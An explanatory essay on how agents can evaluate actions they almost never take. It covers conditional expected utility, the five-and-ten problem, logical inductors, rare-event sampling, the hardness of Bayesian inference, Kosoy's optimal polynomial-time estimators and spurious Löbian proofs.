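# Approximating expected utility for very unlikely actions and circumstances

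## Why must an agent evaluate actions it will almost certainly not take?

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. It applies to any agent, which is anything that chooses between actions, such as a person, a company or a computer program. The agent assigns each possible outcome a utility, a number that measures how strongly it prefers that outcome. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities given that action. The agent should choose the action with the highest expected utility.

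To choose the action with the highest expected utility, an agent needs an estimate for every available action, including those it will reject, and it can often tell beforehand which those are. A driver on a mountain road is virtually certain not to steer over the edge, yet she stays on the road because of her estimate of what would happen if she did. Steering over the edge is for her an untaken action, meaning an available action that the agent is certain, or nearly certain, not to take. Its probability is negligible, so small that ordinary estimates cannot distinguish it from zero, though it may be positive. The usual formula for averaging over such rare cases becomes unreliable as their probability shrinks, and it fails at zero.

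### A probability in the denominator

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces expected utility with a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella. The probability of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella has a utility of 5 in any weather, while leaving it at home has a utility of 0 if it rains and 10 if it stays dry. The expected utility is 5 for carrying it and 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 for leaving it, so the walker should take the umbrella.

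The weather in this example has nothing to do with the choice. Often an action does go together with some outcomes more than others, and the agent can allow for this by averaging only over the cases in which it takes the action. The result is the conditional expected utility:

E[U | A=a] = E[U·1(A=a)] / P(A=a)

Here U is the utility, A is the action the agent takes, and a is the action being evaluated. The term 1(A=a) is 1 when the agent takes a and 0 otherwise, so the numerator adds up utility only over cases where the agent takes a. Dividing by P(A=a) corrects for how rare those cases are.

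Suppose the walker leaves the umbrella at home on one walk in a hundred, regardless of the weather. Leaving it and staying dry has a probability of 0.004 and adds 0.04 to the numerator, while leaving it and getting wet adds nothing. Dividing 0.04 by 0.01, the probability of leaving the umbrella, gives 4, as before. If the walker leaves it only once in a million walks, the numerator is 0.000004 and the denominator is 0.000001, which still gives 4. But if the walker never leaves it, both numbers are zero, and 0/0 is undefined.

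### Two rules for ranking actions

Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks actions by conditional expected utility. Its classic exposition is Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965). EDT treats an action as evidence, and the agent prefers the action it would be most pleased to learn it had taken. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, applies the rule to a student who is 90% confident of passing an exam if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. If she studies, passing has a utility of 1 and failing has a utility of −8. If she does not, the utilities are 5 and −2, because she has had more fun. Studying therefore has an expected utility of 0.1, and not studying has one of −0.6. The derivation behind this method explicitly requires the agent's credence in the action to be greater than zero.

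Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks actions by what they would cause. In a version that goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, the agent lists the states of the world it cannot influence, holds their probabilities fixed, works out what the action would lead to in each state, and averages over the states. CDT and EDT agree when the choice gives no evidence about the states and the action and state together determine the outcome. They disagree in Newcomb's problem. A predictor has put £1,000,000 in a closed box if she foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if she foresaw that the agent would also take an open box holding £1,000. Under EDT, if the agent is 95% confident in the predictor, taking one box is worth £950,000 and taking both is worth £51,000. Under CDT, the agent takes both, because the predictor has already filled or left empty the closed box, and the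 open box adds £1,000 in either case. Philosophers have disagreed about the case for more than fifty years.

One way to make CDT precise is to use computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal models, which are diagrams of variables with arrows from causes to effects. In the procedure described in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), the agent finds the node for its own action, cuts the arrows leading into it, sets it to a, and traces the effects forward. This intervention, written do(A=a), doesn't require dividing by P(A=a), so it works even for an action of probability zero, provided the agent has a causal model that covers what the action would do.

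### An agent that can predict itself

Ordinary decision problems rarely run into 0/0, because they describe the agent from outside. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares such an agent to someone playing a video game, who presses buttons and sees the game respond but never has to think about himself as an object in the game. An embedded agent, by contrast, is part of the world it reasons about. It is made of the same materials as everything around it and can study itself as it studies other things, so it can predict its own actions.

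Standard probability theory makes it hard for an agent to avoid predicting its own action. An ideal Bayesian reasoner assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, including what a given deterministic program outputs on a given input. If the agent is such a program and knows its own source code and input, it already knows what it will do.

The five-and-ten problem is the simplest case in which this causes trouble. An agent that cares only about money can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It starts undecided, with a probability of 0.5 on each action. The expected utility of taking the five is (0.5 × 5) / 0.5 = 5, and the expected utility of taking the ten is (0.5 × 10) / 0.5 = 10, so the agent takes the ten.

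Now suppose the agent reasons about itself before it acts. It knows that it picks the larger value, so it concludes that it will take the ten and updates to P(A=10) = 1 and P(A=5) = 0. The value of the ten is still 10. The value of the five is now undefined, because no case remains in which the agent takes it, so the numerator and denominator are both zero. The agent's prediction was correct, but the agent can no longer make the comparison that justified taking the ten.

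An agent could try to avoid the problem by calculating expected utilities before it knows what it will choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi held a principled version of this view, that someone deciding freely should assign no probabilities to the acts under deliberation. This would make the problem worse for EDT, because without those probabilities the ratio has no denominator for any action, including the good one. CDT is unaffected, because Savage's calculation never uses the probability of an act. A reader commenting on the post *An environment for studying counterfactuals* makes a weaker suggestion, that an agent that hasn't finished thinking might still find a good argument for any option, and that this natural uncertainty should be enough. It may be enough for a new and difficult choice, but it helps little when an agent faces the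 same two banknotes for the thousandth time.

Demski and Garrabrant argue that the theory of what "the consequences of an action" are has a gap, which appears even in a choice with no uncertainty, where the agent only has to pick the larger sum of money. People take the ten dollars without difficulty, and Demski and Garrabrant do not predict that intelligent machines will be unable to choose.

Real reasoners do not know every logical truth, and a logical inductor models reasoning under that limit. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) defines it as an algorithm that uses a simulated market of traders to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what a program will output. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, and its price serves as the statement's probability. The algorithm must ensure,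 roughly, that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy and limited tolerance for risk can earn unbounded profits. Traders can also bet on a statement X conditional on Y by buying one share in "X and Y" and selling p shares in Y, where p is the price of "X and Y" divided by the price of Y. The two trades have no net cost, and if Y turns out false, all the shares are worthless and the bet is off.

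Such a market can leave an embedded agent unsure of its own output for a while, so that P(A=5) is negligible but not zero. *An environment for studying counterfactuals* starts from this situation and examines how to condition on such an unlikely statement. The bets that would determine the conditional probabilities are almost always called off, because the statement almost always turns out to be false.

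### Undefined, hard to compute, or uninformative

Three separate things can be wrong with the value of an untaken action, and fixing one may not fix the others.

When an action has probability exactly zero, its conditional expected utility may be undefined. A convention can supply a value, but that value carries no information about the action. Garrabrant and colleagues set every conditional probability to 1 when the condition has probability zero, a choice they call nonstandard and made to simplify their proofs. If an agent has ruled out taking the five, then conditional on taking it, the agent is certain both that it receives five dollars and that it receives nothing. Under their definition of expected value, on a scale from 0 to 1, every ruled-out action gets the best possible score of 1. They did not propose the convention as a way to choose actions, and they list sensible answers about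 impossible suppositions among their open problems. They use Fermat's last theorem as an example. In 1993 a mathematician could sensibly discuss what would follow if the theorem were false, but once it was proved, its falsity was a contradiction, from which anything follows. They see intuitive reasons to expect a logical inductor to have reasonable beliefs about such cases before the proof arrives, but they have no theorem that guarantees it.

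The value may instead exist but be hard to compute, because dividing by a tiny probability magnifies any error in the numerator. In the umbrella example, with P(leave) = 0.01, an error of 0.001 in the numerator changes the answer by 0.1. With P(leave) = 0.0001, the same error changes it by 10, which is the full difference in utility between a soaking and a pleasant walk. Garrabrant and colleagues describe an inductor that has not yet learned how "and" works. It might assign 0.12 to "X and Y" and 0.01 to Y, which gives a conditional probability of 1,200 per cent. They cap the figure at 100 per cent, which makes it a valid probability but does not make it accurate. More computation or better data can, at least in principle, correct such errors.

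More computation doesn't help when an action's conditional expected utility is correct but doesn't show what the action would do. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left of two paths and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the left path is worth 5, the right path is worth 10, and the harm from damaged circuits is 20. Since the agent goes right only when it is damaged, the conditional expected utility of going right is exactly 10 − 20 = −10. The agent therefore goes left and gets 5 each time, although it would get 10 if it went right undamaged. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that the undefined ratio is only part of EDT's problem. The distribution given an action also reflects whatever would in fact have brought the action about, and this may have no bearing on what the action would do.

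*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* distinguishes two ways of supposing something, such as that Germany had nuclear weapons in 1944. The first is to add the supposition to everything else we believe, including that Hitler never used such weapons, and infer that something stopped him, perhaps sabotage. The second is to ask what would have happened if Germany had had them. Hitler would probably have used them. If an agent that knows it loves money supposes in the first way that it takes the five, it must conclude something odd about itself or the banknotes. Demski and Garrabrant's human example is "I'd have to be blind!" If the agent supposes this in the second way, it concludes that it would have five dollars. The odd conclusion is harmless for a person, because associating the five with blindness is another reason to take the ten. But a program can hold an equally odd belief about taking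 the ten, take the five because of it, and so may never test the belief.

The post *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* defends the conditional value as the right target and concludes that EDT has the right counterfactuals after all. It argues that a bettor can guarantee a loss for any agent whose expectations about what an action would do differ from its conditional expectations. The post also grants that EDT agents do "silly things" in at least one known problem. The betting argument is weakest for actions the agent almost never takes, where the difficulty is worst, because a bet conditional on an action is called off if the agent does something else, so an agent that never takes the action never loses the money.

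### Unlikely actions and unlikely circumstances

Under the formulas, an agent can't leave an unlikely action out of the calculation the way it can leave out most unlikely circumstances. A circumstance s enters the value of an action as one term in a sum, P(s | A=a) × U(a, s), so its influence shrinks along with its probability. In one of Soares and Fallenstein's examples, a program that trades shares assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. The scandal lowers the expected value of its position by $600,000. If the chance were one in a billion, ignoring the scandal would make the program wrong by only 15 cents. A circumstance that unlikely would matter only if the loss were very large.

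The probability of an action does not shrink its value in this way, because the division cancels it. Leaving the umbrella at home is worth 4 whether the walker does it once in a hundred walks or once in a million. The rarity of an action also does not limit how much an agent can lose by misjudging it. Suppose the agent on the left-hand path goes right once in a billion times. It still loses 5 on nearly every journey through its mistake about the right-hand path, since with a correct estimate it would go right every time. How an agent values an action directly affects the chance that it takes that action, whereas the trading program's estimate of a scandal's effects does not change the chance of a scandal.

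The cosmic-ray case also involves both an unlikely action and an unlikely circumstance. When evaluating the left path, the agent can safely ignore the ray, because at one in a billion it changes the value by only a few hundred-millionths. But given that the agent goes right, the ray has a probability of 1 and determines the value of going right. So an agent that ignores every circumstance too unlikely to matter for its usual actions may ignore the one that determines the conditional value of an action it almost never takes.

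## How hard is it to compute an expectation given a very unlikely event?

Suppose a driver takes a mountain pass on one trip in a million. When she does, the road is dry nine times in ten, for a utility of 12, and icy one time in ten, for a utility of −8. The conditional expected utility of taking the pass is then 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × (−8) = 10. This is easy to compute only because the example states how often the pass is icy when she takes it. An agent usually has to derive the conditional expected utility from a model of everything it might do, in which trips over the pass are a tiny fraction of the cases.

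### Small errors in a small numerator

Here P(A=a) is 10⁻⁶ and the true value is 10, so the numerator E[U·1(A=a)] is 10⁻⁵. An error of 10⁻⁶ in the numerator changes the answer by 1, and an error of up to 10⁻⁵ can make it anything between 0 and 20. If the main road is worth 5, an agent with the larger error can't tell which road is better.

Errors in the denominator matter too, even when the numerator is correct. If the agent thinks it takes the pass once in two million trips, the estimated value doubles to 20. If it thinks it takes the pass twice in a million trips, the estimate falls to 5. The agent therefore needs to estimate both the numerator and the denominator to within a few per cent of their tiny true values.

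Errors in the numerator and denominator can cancel when they have the same cause. Suppose an agent overestimates how often it takes the pass by a factor of two, but is right about how those trips go. It doubles both numbers, so their ratio is still 10. This is a reason to compute both from the same set of cases.

### Rejection sampling

The simplest way to do this is rejection sampling. The agent draws complete cases at random from its model, discards those where it does not take a, and averages the utility over the rest. The method needs only a model that can generate cases, not a formula for the conditional distribution.

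This method is slow when P(A=a) is small. Each usable case takes 1/P(A=a) draws on average, so 100 usable cases at P(A=a) = 10⁻⁶ need about 10⁸ draws. That is about 28 hours of computing if each draw takes a millisecond, and more than three years if each takes a second, as it might in a detailed simulation.

A hundred usable cases is also a small sample. The utility of a trip over the pass has a standard deviation σ of 6, so the average of 100 trips has a standard error of 0.6, and halving that error takes four times as many draws. In general, the mean squared error after N draws is about σ² / (N·P(A=a)), which is again inversely proportional to the probability of the action.

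With only a million draws, there is a 37% chance that the agent has no usable case, so its estimate is 0/0 even though the action is possible. There is another 37% chance that it has exactly one usable case, which makes its estimate either 12 or −8.

Estimating the small probability itself is no easier. By the zero-one estimator theorem, 4 ln(2/δ) / (με²) trials are enough to estimate a probability μ to within a relative error ε, with a chance of failure of at most δ. That is about 1.5 billion trials for μ = 10⁻⁶, a relative error of 10% and a 5% chance of failure. Dagum and Chavez (1993), in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks*, single out probabilities close to zero as a problem for simulation algorithms that rely on this theorem.

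### Importance sampling

An agent can avoid most of the waste by drawing the rare cases on purpose. In importance sampling, it draws from a different distribution q, called the proposal, which includes the action far more often, and then corrects for this with weights. If the model gives a case x the probability p(x) and the proposal gives it q(x), the weight of the case is w(x) = p(x)/q(x). The estimate is

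E[U | A=a] ≈ Σ w(x)·U(x) / Σ w(x)

where both sums run over the drawn cases in which the agent takes a.

Suppose the proposal always sends the driver over the pass and makes the road icy half the time. The probability of a dry trip over the pass under the model is 9 × 10⁻⁷, so a dry draw has a weight of 9 × 10⁻⁷ / 0.5 = 1.8 × 10⁻⁶. The probability of an icy trip is 10⁻⁷, so an icy draw has a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁷. If 100 draws give 50 dry and 50 icy trips, the top sum is 50 × 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ × 12 − 50 × 2 × 10⁻⁷ × 8 = 10⁻³ and the bottom sum is 10⁻⁴. Their ratio is 10, which is the right answer. Rejection sampling needed a hundred million draws to do the same. The average weight is 10⁻⁶, which is the probability of taking the pass.

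The method depends heavily on the proposal. Suppose that the proposal always sends the driver over the pass, as before, but makes the road icy only once in a thousand draws. Then 100 draws have a 90% chance of containing no ice, in which case the estimate is exactly 12 instead of the correct 10. Every draw has the same utility, so the apparent standard error is zero. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², is a common check because it drops when a few heavy weights dominate the sum. Here all the weights are equal, so it is 100, the highest possible value. If one icy trip turns up, its weight exceeds that of all the dry trips together and the estimate drops to about 1.4. With enough draws the estimate would still settle at 10, but the agent cannot tell from a sample without ice that it needs more.

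One natural proposal is to set the action to a, draw everything else as usual, and weight each draw by the probability that the agent takes a in those circumstances. This works very well if the driver takes the pass with probability 10⁻⁶ whatever the weather. The weights are then all equal and cancel, so estimating the conditional value takes no more computation than an ordinary simulation. An extremely rare action can therefore be easy to evaluate, as long as its probability doesn't depend on the circumstances that matter.

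The same proposal gives a poor estimate for the agent that goes right almost only when a cosmic ray has damaged it. Suppose the ray has a probability of 10⁻⁹ and always sends the agent right, while an undamaged agent goes right with a probability of 10⁻¹². Then about 1,000 in every 1,001 rightward journeys involve damage, and the conditional expected utility of going right is −9.98. But a million draws from this proposal will almost certainly contain no ray, and the estimate will be 10. That is wrong by nearly 20, though the mistake helps in this case because an undamaged agent would get 10 by going right. The agent could catch the mistake if it had a separate estimate of how often it goes right, because the average weight implies a probability of 10⁻¹², about a thousandth of the true figure.

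A good proposal therefore requires some knowledge of why the agent would take the action, which the agent often lacks. Researchers have refined the idea for particular uses, such as favouring cases where much utility is at stake or estimating how often a language model produces a very rare output. However, these methods also depend on finding the cases that matter.

### Why no method is fast in every case

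Computer scientists have studied the same problem in Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables connected by arrows, with a table for each variable that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables pointing to it. Inference means computing the probability of one variable's value given the evidence, which is the observed values of other variables. To evaluate an action, an agent would enter the action as evidence and compute the probability of each possible outcome.

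*Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, a post from the machine learning group Princeton LIPS, draws on two results about the limits of inference. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, and Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating conditional probabilities in them is also NP-hard. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also give fast methods for a huge family of other problems, including many in scheduling and circuit design, for which nobody has found one. A method is fast in this sense if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

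Even a rough approximation is hard to compute. For example, a network could have n fair coins and a final node that is true exactly when the coins meet a list of requirements, such as "coin 3 is heads, or coin 7 is tails, or coin 9 is heads". Each combination of heads and tails has a probability of 1/2ⁿ, so multiplying the final node's exact probability by 2ⁿ gives the number of combinations that meet all the requirements. Even deciding whether any combination meets them all is NP-hard.

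Suppose someone has a fast method that estimates conditional probabilities with an error below one half. She enters "the final node is true" as evidence and asks for the probability that coin 1 is heads. If coin 1 is heads in every solution, the true probability is 1 and the estimate is above one half. If it is tails in every solution, the estimate is below one half. If it is heads in some solutions and tails in others, either choice works. She sets the coin to heads if the estimate is above one half and to tails otherwise, adds this to the evidence and moves on to coin 2. After n steps she has a solution, if one exists, and she can check it directly. So a method that only has to distinguish "certain" from "impossible" would solve every such puzzle.

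The evidence in this argument can be extremely improbable. With 20 coins and one solution, the final node is true with probability 1/1,048,576, close to the driver's one in a million, and a computer can try all the combinations in a moment. With 100 coins, the probability is about 10⁻³⁰, and trying them all is infeasible. NP-hardness describes how the time needed for the worst cases grows as problems get larger, so it does not imply that any particular one-in-a-million action is hard to evaluate.

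The problem remains when the only evidence is a single action. Dagum and Luby (1997) state in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* that approximation "in any sense" is NP-hard even with one evidence node, if the network may contain conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. An untaken action is a single evidence node whose table contains such a probability. Dagum and Chavez describe a related obstacle for simulation. The number of trials required by the zero-one estimator theorem is finite only if the probability being estimated is not zero, and deciding whether it is zero is NP-hard. An agent may therefore be unable to find out in advance whether any number of trials would be enough.

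Inference is much easier when the evidence is not too improbable. Rejection sampling draws cases from a Bayesian network and keeps those that fit the evidence. Each draw takes little compute, because the variables can be filled in one at a time along the arrows, so the method is fast whenever a reasonable share of the draws fits. If every entry in every table is at least 0.1, then evidence about one variable has a probability of at least 0.1, and 100 usable cases take at most about 1,000 draws on average. Evidence about six variables could still have a probability of only 10⁻⁶. Dagum and Luby improve on rejection sampling with a weighted sampling algorithm that is provably fast for networks without extreme probabilities, as long as the evidence covers only a few variables. Many practical problems are manageable even without such a guarantee. In *A Randomized Approximation Algorithm for Probabilistic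 Inference on Bayesian Belief Networks*, Chavez and Cooper (1990) accept that inference is "almost certainly intractable" in general, but present a randomized method that is efficient "in many circumstances".

An agent could try to draw cases directly from the conditional distribution without computing their probabilities. Markov chain Monte Carlo does this by moving step by step from one case that fits the evidence to another. Princeton LIPS notes that, under reasonable assumptions, there are distributions that can be sampled quickly even though their probabilities can't be computed quickly. Samples would be enough to estimate an average. But sampling doesn't avoid the difficulty for Bayesian networks in general, because anyone who could quickly sample solutions to the coin puzzle could also quickly solve it.

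### The best estimate a limited agent can make

If no fast method is always accurate, we can still look for the most accurate fast method. *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) develops a theory of such estimates, starting with an example. A car passes with the licence plate 7614829, and a friend offers 10 to 1 that the number is composite. Nobody present can factor it in their head, but it is odd and not divisible by 3 or 5, so the known density of primes gives it about a 22% chance of being prime. On that estimate, betting that it is prime is worthwhile, although the number is actually 271 × 28,099. The uncertainty comes from a lack of computing power, since the number itself contains all the information needed to settle the question.

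In the formal version, a question x is drawn from a distribution D, and f(x) is the true answer, a number within fixed limits. Both the distribution and the time allowed depend on a size parameter K. A polynomial-time estimator P is optimal if its mean squared error, E[(P − f)²], is no greater than that of any other polynomial-time estimator, up to a difference in a chosen class F of small errors. For example, F can contain the errors that shrink faster than 1/K, 1/K², 1/K³ and so on for every power as K grows. An optimal estimator can still be inaccurate. Kosoy shows that always answering one half is optimal for some questions built from cryptographic functions.

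The theorems on conditional expectation use a closely related condition, which Kosoy calls F♯-optimality. An estimator is F♯-optimal if its error P − f has no exploitable pattern. More exactly, |E[(P − f)·S]| must belong to F for every bounded quantity S that an equally limited algorithm can compute from the question and the estimate. Every F♯-optimal estimator is also optimal in the first sense.

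Let L be the set of cases that meet some condition, and let D(L) be its probability. When an agent evaluates an action a, L contains the cases in which it takes a, D(L) is P(A=a), and f is the utility. The function 1_L is 1 on L and 0 elsewhere, so the average of 1_L·f is the numerator from before. D|L is the distribution restricted to L. Both theorems assume that D(L) > 0 for every K. They also use a larger class of errors, F_L, which contains every bounded function of the form ε/D(L), with ε in F.

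Suppose P₁ is an F♯-optimal estimator for 1_L over D, and P₂ is an F♯-optimal estimator for 1_L·f over D. Let M be a rational upper bound on |f|. Then, by Theorem 3.3, the ratio P₂/P₁, clipped to [−M, M] and set to M wherever P₁ is zero, is an F_L♯-optimal estimator for f over D|L.

Theorem 3.2 gives a result in the opposite direction. If P₁ is again F♯-optimal for 1_L over D, and P₃ is an F_L♯-optimal estimator for f over D|L, then the product P₁·P₃ is an F♯-optimal estimator for 1_L·f over D.

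The probability of the condition affects the permitted error through F_L. The proof of Theorem 3.3 first shows that the error within L, multiplied by D(L), belongs to F. Dividing by D(L) then shows that the error itself belongs to F_L. Suppose that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that, at some size, the permitted error before this division is 10⁻¹². If the agent takes the action half the time, the permitted error for the ratio is 2 × 10⁻¹². At a probability of 10⁻⁶ it is 10⁻⁶, and at a probability of 10⁻¹² it is 1, the largest mean squared error that estimates on this scale can have. These figures illustrate the division and are not a bound for any real agent, because the theorems only describe what happens as K grows.

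The guarantee can become empty. Let F be the class of errors that shrink faster than every power of 1/K, and suppose D(L) shrinks that fast too. Then any bounded error multiplied by D(L) belongs to F, so every bounded error belongs to F_L. An estimator that always answers 0 is therefore F_L♯-optimal, and so is one that always answers M. The formal theorem still holds because it only requires D(L) to be positive, but Kosoy's informal summary adds the condition that D(L) is "not too small".

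When P₁ is zero, the estimator returns M. This is also a convention, since the proof would work equally well with any other value within the limits. An agent that ranked actions with this formula would give the top score to any action it had ruled out, as it would under the convention that Garrabrant and colleagues use for logical inductors. Kosoy does not propose the formula as a way to choose actions.

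The post *Musings on Exploration* cites Theorem 3.3 to show that estimates get worse as the condition becomes less likely. The guarantee does get weaker, but F_L only limits how bad the estimate can be. The estimate for a one-in-a-million action may be as good as any other if the errors in the numerator and denominator cancel, or if the utility of the rare action is easy to compute.

### Estimating the ratio or the conditional value

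Theorem 3.3 gives a weak guarantee because both of its ingredients are evaluated over all cases. If P(A=a) is 10⁻⁶ and an estimator of 1_L·f is wrong by 1 in every case in L, those errors add only 10⁻⁶ to its overall mean squared error, but they add 1 to its mean squared error on L alone. The estimator can therefore meet an overall standard that ignores differences of 10⁻⁶. Theorem 3.2 reflects the same asymmetry, since a rough estimate of the conditional value is enough for a good estimate of the numerator because multiplying by a tiny probability shrinks the error.

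It would therefore be better to estimate the conditional value directly, measuring the error over D|L. Kosoy thinks that, for a Bayesian, a conditional expectation more naturally means the best estimate of f(x) for someone who has been promised that x is in L. If an agent can find an F♯-optimal estimator for this problem, the estimator's error is in F and is no longer divided by D(L).

The difficulty is finding such an estimator. Kosoy proves that, for a particular class of errors, an optimal estimator exists whenever a fast algorithm can generate questions together with answers that are right on average. The estimator tries every short program on a batch of these examples and uses the one with the lowest average squared error. For a conditional estimate, the examples have to come from D|L. If the agent can only get them by drawing from D and rejecting the draws outside L, each example takes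 1/D(L) draws on average, so the agent avoids losing accuracy by using more computing time.

An agent can sometimes get examples of an unlikely action with less computation by simulating the action directly. A chess program can evaluate a terrible move by making it on an imaginary board and playing on, however unlikely it is to choose that move in a real game. A learned value function, which maps situations and actions to estimates, can be trained on examples produced this way. But to estimate the conditional expected utility, the agent needs examples that also reproduce the circumstances in which it really would take the action. Otherwise it may estimate the action's value in the wrong circumstances.

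Even a good direct estimate is tested only on cases in L. An agent is usually in a case outside L, where it will not take a, and it wants to know what would happen if it did. Two estimators that are both optimal over D|L must nearly agree on average within L, but they may differ greatly elsewhere. Kosoy's Theorem 5.4 shows that they also agree outside L if an F♯-optimal estimate of whether x is in L is at least some fraction c of D(L) for every x. The two conditional estimates then differ, on average over all of D, by an amount in F_L divided by c.

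In effect, the condition requires that a limited agent can't easily recognise the cases in which it won't take the action. A driver who takes the pass at random satisfies the condition with c close to 1, because every trip looks about equally likely to go over it. The division by D(L) remains, so a probability of one in a million is still a handicap. If she can tell before setting out that today's trip will not go over the pass, her estimated probability of taking it today is close to zero, and so is c. The theorem is then no longer useful for estimating what the pass would be like today.

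## Why can a false estimate of an untaken action persist?

Suppose the driver tries the pass for the first time, meets ice and gets a utility of −8. The pass is worth 10 on average and the main road only 5, but if she judges the pass by that one trip, she will take the main road from then on. She never makes the second trip that would correct her estimate, so she loses an average of 5 in utility on every later journey.

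A driver who overestimates a road, expecting 20 when it is worth 2, takes it and soon lowers her estimate. An agent that always chooses the action that looks best keeps testing the actions it overrates until they no longer look best, but it stops testing the ones it underrates. Some overestimates also persist, when the action still looks worse than the best one, but they don't lead the agent to a worse choice.

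The driver's mistake is crude, because a single trip is weak evidence. But theorists have constructed agents that reason far better than any driver and still get stuck in the loop.

### The trader who never has to pay

In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant (2017) considers an agent that repeatedly faces the five-and-ten problem and relies on a logical inductor, a simulated market that prices mathematical statements. In each round, the agent compares the market's expected payoff conditional on taking the five with its expected payoff conditional on taking the ten, and takes the bill with the higher figure. The payoff is the value of the bill, so the agent ought to learn to take the ten, but Garrabrant describes a logical inductor with which it keeps taking the five.

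In this market, one trader starts with most of the money. Every round, it spends everything on conditional bets that push the expected payoff to 5 if the agent takes the five and to, say, 0 if it takes the ten. No other trader has enough money to move these estimates much. The agent compares them and takes the five. The trader loses nothing on its bets about the five because they were accurate. Its bets about the ten were false, but the market cancels them because the agent did not take the ten. The trader therefore has all its money back for the next round.

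The trader needs the market to settle each round before the next one starts. If settlement takes longer, the trader can use the same trick on rounds spaced further apart.

A logical inductor is supposed to be very good at learning patterns. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives the intuitive reason: if prices fail to reflect a pattern that an efficient method can find, a clever trader can use the pattern to make money. "Taking the ten pays ten" is a very simple pattern. But a trader who knows it can profit only by betting against the rich trader on what happens if the agent takes the ten, and the market cancels that bet too. So nobody can make money from the false price, and the market still counts as a logical inductor.

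Another theorem in the same paper guarantees that, in the long run, a logical inductor gives a positive probability to every statement that its underlying theory cannot disprove. Once the agent has taken the five in a given round, this guarantee no longer covers the statement that it took the ten in that round, because the agent is a deterministic program and the theory can disprove the statement.

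One commenter under Garrabrant's post suggests adding traders with enough money to keep the market's probability of each action above some small number, in the hope of bankrupting the rich trader. A reply explains that this fails because the rich trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes the ten, whatever probability the market gives that action. This is one reason many proposed remedies make the agent occasionally act at random.

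Another commenter would require the market to obey propositional logic and give probability 1 to anything that has a proof. That would solve this example, because "if the agent takes the ten, it gets ten" follows directly from the payoff rule. The commenter grants that the example is only an illustration. Logical inductors are meant for problems where the agent lacks the computing power to prove what its actions lead to and must generalise from experience instead.

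### A valid proof that the ten is worth nothing

An agent that relies on proofs can also get stuck, in a different way. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that knows its own program and the program of its universe, which pays 5 if the agent takes the five and 10 if it takes the ten. The agent searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five, I get x, and if I take the ten, I get y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the five, even though the ten pays more.

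The argument uses Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic. Under this theorem, a formal system that can prove the sentence "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P itself. A consistent system can therefore prove such a sentence only for statements that it can prove anyway, so it cannot prove in general that its own proofs are reliable.

Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the five, it gets 5, and if it takes the ten, it gets 0".

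1. If the agent takes the five, it gets 5. This follows from the program of the universe.
2. If the agent takes the five, then the statement "if it takes the ten, it gets 0" is true. In formal logic, an if-then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part false. An agent that takes the five does not take the ten, so the first part is false.
3. If the agent takes the five, P is true. This combines steps 1 and 2.
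4. If P is provable, the agent takes the five. Its search is long enough to find the proof, and 5 is greater than 0.
5. If P is provable, P is true. This combines steps 4 and 3.
6. P is provable. The agent's formal system can carry out steps 1 to 5 itself, so Löb's theorem applies.
7. The agent takes the five. This follows from steps 4 and 6.

Each of these steps is valid, and P is true because the agent does not take the ten. The fault is that the agent's program treats a true if-then statement as a forecast of what would happen if it took the ten. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof spurious. A longer search does not help, because it only makes the agent more likely to find the proof.

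*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* reduces the argument to a simpler case. An agent can drink coffee, for a utility of 1, or kill itself, for a utility of −100. It follows the rule "if I can prove that I will kill myself, I do so; otherwise I drink coffee". Since a proof that it will kill itself would make it do so, Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists, and the agent dies. The rule is obviously bad, because a proof that one will do something is no reason to do it. The agent with the banknotes follows a similar rule, but less obviously.

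Step 4 is the most disputed. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that even if a proof of P exists, the agent might first find a proof that favours the ten and stop there. This objection doesn't apply to Demski and Garrabrant's agent, but only because its design is lopsided, which they admit is a slight cheat. The agent takes the five if it finds any proof that favours the five, and otherwise takes the ten.

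The objection does apply to an agent that treats both bills alike. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows that the argument works for such an agent only if it knows something about the order of its own search, for example that it would find a proof of "if I take the ten, I get 0" before a proof of any other payoff for the ten. Without a restriction like this, the same argument would also prove that the agent takes the ten, and the formal system would contradict itself.

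An even-handed agent that looks at short proofs first takes the ten in this simple problem, because the ordinary proofs about both bills are short. This safeguard can fail if the part of the universe's program that pays 10 includes a long calculation, as in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (cousin_it, 2012). A spurious proof can then be shorter than an ordinary proof about the ten, because only the ordinary proof has to work through the calculation.

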